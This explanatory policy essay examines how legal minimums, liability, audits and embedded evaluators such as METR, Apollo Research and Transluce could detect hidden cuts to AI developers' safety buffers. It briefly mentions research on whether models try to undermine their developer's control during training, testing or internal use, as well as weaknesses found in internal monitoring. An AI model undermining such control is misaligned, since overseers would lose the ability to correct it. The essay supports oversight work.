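Liability and a legal minimum can also weaken each other. If meeting the minimum protected developers from lawsuits, they would have less reason to exceed it. The blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed avoids this by holding developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. But it states this as a single principle, and the institute thought the force of the other rules would depend on turning that principle into a workable standard.

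Insurance might help with the limit on what developers can pay. Insurers would also have a reason to charge more when safeguards are thin, so premiums would reflect a buffer that customers can't see. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there are almost none from catastrophic AI accidents.

A shared loss fund, modeled on a clearing house's default fund, would give AI developers a reason to care about each other's safeguards. Wang, Capponi and Zhang's theory of clearing houses supports the idea, but it may not apply well to AI. A clearing house can calculate the loss from a failed trade, whereas AI developers would have to agree on a monetary value for harms such as the theft of a hospital database or a death.

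### Would a minimum go out of date?

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They said this threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but might cover hundreds within a few years.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he recommends a competitive market of independent verifiers instead. This would keep the methods up to date, but verifiers might also compete for developers' business by being lenient.

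A law would work better if it set the aim and left the numbers to rules that are easier to change. The 99% standard for margin has lasted because it doesn't fix a dollar amount. A law could similarly cap the chance of missing a dangerous model at 1% and let a regulator update the tests. The Code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. American regulators took 12 years to act on OneChicago's request for a lower minimum margin, which would be too slow for AI rules.

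### Would developers move abroad?

Osaka's experience is a reason to take this seriously, but an AI law can apply based on where a model is sold rather than where its developer is based. The EU's rules cover models on the EU market, which is why OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary to comply with them. A developer that moved its headquarters would still have to follow those rules unless it also gave up its European customers.

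This works less well for models that a company uses only internally, or that anyone can download from another country. A strict minimum in one country could also delay releases there while the same model is sold elsewhere. People there might then be hardly any safer, since an attacker can use the model from abroad. A minimum shared by the few countries with leading developers would avoid much of this problem, but Japan and Singapore couldn't agree even on margins for a single futures contract.

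### Would it help the biggest companies?

Rules with fixed costs are easier for large companies to bear. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 10% for one that earns $200 million.

The usual solution is to exempt small companies or ask less of them, as New York's revenue threshold and the FRONTIER Act's tiers do. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The Code handles this better by letting small companies report in less detail without excusing them from keeping a safety margin. Governments could also pay for small developers' tests.

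Some rules would help small companies compete. If a careful newcomer has to match a careless leader's release dates, a minimum testing period for everyone reduces the leader's advantage. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) makes a related argument that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

The leading companies also do not always ask for the strictest rules. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. If a demanding minimum mainly protected the leaders from competition, Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to propose one.

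## Could outside inspectors notice a hidden reduction at an AI developer?

Outside inspectors could notice a hidden reduction if they can compare what the company does now with what it did before. An inspector who sees only the latest model usually can't. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which could make this comparison possible. But both companies can keep some of the findings from the public, and no law requires them to let the evaluators stay.

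### What an inspector would need to see

The supervisor of a clearing house starts from a margin model it has approved, so it can measure any change against that. Nobody approves an AI developer's testing schedule, so an inspector has to work out from old records what the company used to do. Suppose a company's files on its last three models contain the following:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
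|---|---|---|---|
| Testing planned | 40 days | 40 days | 20 days |
| Testing done | 41 days | 22 days | 20 days |
| Who approved the change | No change | Head of product | Head of safety |
| Reason given | None | A rival's launch | New automated tests |

An inspector who saw only Model C's file would find that the company followed its plan exactly. The earlier files show that the company first broke its plan because of a rival, then adopted a new plan that matched what it had done.

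The head of safety's reason might still be good. To find out, the inspector could run the new automated tests on Model A and see whether they catch the faults that people found in its last 20 days of testing.

Outside testers cannot learn any of this history from a finished model, which until recently was often all they received. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls, such as how it responds to worrying behavior, as on the model itself.

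A safeguard can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A record of approved changes won't contain a gap that nobody approved, so inspectors also need to take measurements. If a gap left one conversation in 20 unscreened, an inspector who checked the logs of 50 random conversations would have a 92% chance of finding it.

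An inspector could start with the safeguards Anthropic describes in its Risk Reports. Under its safety policy, Anthropic promises either to keep to those descriptions or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

This makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly cut a buffer it has described. But Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy, and it can make them before telling anyone outside the company. A clearing house in the EU, by contrast, needs approval before significantly changing its margin model.

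### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wanted evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions.

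Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

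In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

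Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as an employee would have | A handful of models, selected tests, records of past tests and training, and safety documents |
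| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings without a company veto | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information |
| Money | No payment; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | No payment; OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and workspace |
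| Who can end it | Anthropic could withdraw access, since the arrangement is voluntary | It ends by itself, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any extra access in the meantime |

Six people from Apollo Research are spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them during training, testing or internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped" and says OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work.

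Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears to be much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to be retreating from Altman's promise, but he welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

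Transluce's terms are fairly good for detecting a hidden cut. Its staff will see records of earlier tests, so they can compare current tests with them. They will also report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused, so readers would at least know if OpenAI withheld last year's test plans, for example.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a bigger problem, because safeguards inside the company are among the hardest for outsiders to see. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public would have to trust the committee to act on them.

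Outside reviews can also find weaknesses in safeguards that the public never sees. According to METR's *Updates*, a review published in October 2026 found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### How fast was Anthropic improving its models?

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what an inspector can learn from a company's private records. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

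The result mattered because some of Anthropic's strictest commitments apply once AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic acknowledged in its public Risk Report in August that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

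The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't exactly false. But someone who read only the public version couldn't have known that the company was unsure whether it had already crossed the threshold.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on the main capabilities index (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

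With that much uncertainty, a developer that wants a buffer has to act well before its estimated speed-up reaches two. If the error is about the same percentage in both directions, the developer would have to act at a measured speed-up of about 1.4 to have only a 1% chance of missing a true doubling.

METR's estimate also depended on how it analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave a lower figure, 1.4, which METR said might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

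METR agreed with Anthropic that the models covered by the August report posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagreed about an early warning and about how much doubt the company should have shared.

### What the public still couldn't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted information. METR published a table of the main evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they hid.

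Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and roughly how uncertain it is, but they can't redo the analysis. This matters because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

A second inspector with access to the same evidence would help. But Anthropic's safety policy lets it divide a Risk Report among reviewers by expertise, so each part might get only one outside opinion.

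METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. An inspector who has to ask for records can miss a hidden reduction by not knowing which records to ask for.

Outside inspection can also be slow. METR published its criticism nearly 12 weeks after the Risk Report came out. An inspector working at that pace might discover a shortened test only after the model had been on sale for weeks.

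Still, METR found a difference between what a company told the public and what it wrote privately. METR was measuring progress, not safeguards, but finding a hidden cut in testing would involve much the same work.

### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer can't cancel the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, which is a big advantage over these arrangements. But if auditors only check whether a company followed its published framework, they could miss a cut to a safety margin the company never disclosed.

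About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review does not assess whether the results were safe.

Incident reports, which California already requires and New York soon will, can expose a weak safeguard after it fails. But serious incidents are much rarer than margin breaches at exchanges, so they give less warning that a buffer has shrunk.

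Reports of near misses would give regulators more information. Rules could require a developer to report, for instance, that it had found a filter switched off, or that a model proved more capable after release than its tests had suggested. The eleven-month classifier gap was this kind of information, and it became public because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

Employees may notice a cut sooner than any inspector, because they remember how the company used to work. Much of the evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing came from people who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times. California's law protects whistleblowers, but an employee who reports a cut in an undisclosed buffer may be unable to point to a broken rule, and so may doubt that the law protects them.

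Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It also shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can compare it with the public version. If each independently had a 1% chance of speaking up about a misleading report, the chance that at least one of the 200 did would be 87%. With ten readers, it would be less than 10%.

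### Can evaluators criticize a company that could send them home?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR wasn't independent, that it had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

Gyges also quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

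Anthropic excludes people from formal reviews of its Risk Reports if they have a financial interest in the company, or if they live with its staff or have family or romantic relationships with them. This covers Gyges's example, but not ordinary friendships or an evaluator's wish to be invited back. A former METR researcher told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited partly because companies let testers in voluntarily.

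METR's record is better than this might suggest. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and said it didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic still gave METR more access in October. METR then published its November criticism while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

METR can also withstand losing a partner financially, having raised funding commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. But it can't replace the access a partner provides, and the risk of losing that access might still affect which questions it pursues. A fixed term of access that the company couldn't shorten would reduce the problem.

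Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also has the power to request a review but didn't do so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, but the public shouldn't have to rely on the company's goodwill for such a review.

### Are there enough inspectors?

METR spent about 27 person-weeks on a single question at Anthropic. If checking each of five buffers (testing time, danger thresholds, filters, security and internal monitoring) took as long, one round of inspections at five leading developers would take about 690 person-weeks. Two rounds a year would keep around 30 people busy full time.

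Thirty people isn't many for an industry of this size, but they would need skills that AI companies also hire for, and the same few groups already do much of the work. METR alone has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would also help with staffing, because an inspector could rerun last year's test instead of designing a new one. The inspector could then compare the results directly.

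### Would more disclosure speed up the race?

Companies might take more risks if they disclosed how capable their models are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually take more risks when they know each other's strength. A rival that learned how Anthropic had doubled its pace could copy the method, and just learning that the pace had doubled might make it hurry. So Anthropic had a reasonable argument for redacting some of METR's evidence, though it also had a commercial interest in doing so.

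The argument is much weaker for safeguards. Knowing how many days a company spent on testing, or who shortened the test, doesn't help a rival build a stronger model. Sharing this information could even slow a race, since a cautious developer is more likely to keep a safeguard if it can see that its rivals have kept theirs.

Some facts are harder to classify as public or confidential. Testing dates can reveal when a company plans to launch a model, so the company might publish them only after the release. A filter's miss rate is fairly safe to publish, but a detailed description of the filter could help people get past it, so inspectors could see the description and publish only the rate.

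Letting inspectors see secrets carries some risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on the developer's equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, should reduce the risk.

Anthropic's policy already commits it to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report and to try to give a brief reason. A stricter rule could let a developer redact evidence about capabilities, but not the fact that it had weakened a safeguard. Under that rule, Anthropic could have kept its research methods out of METR's report, but a company that had cut its testing from 40 days to 20 would have to let the inspectors report the cut.
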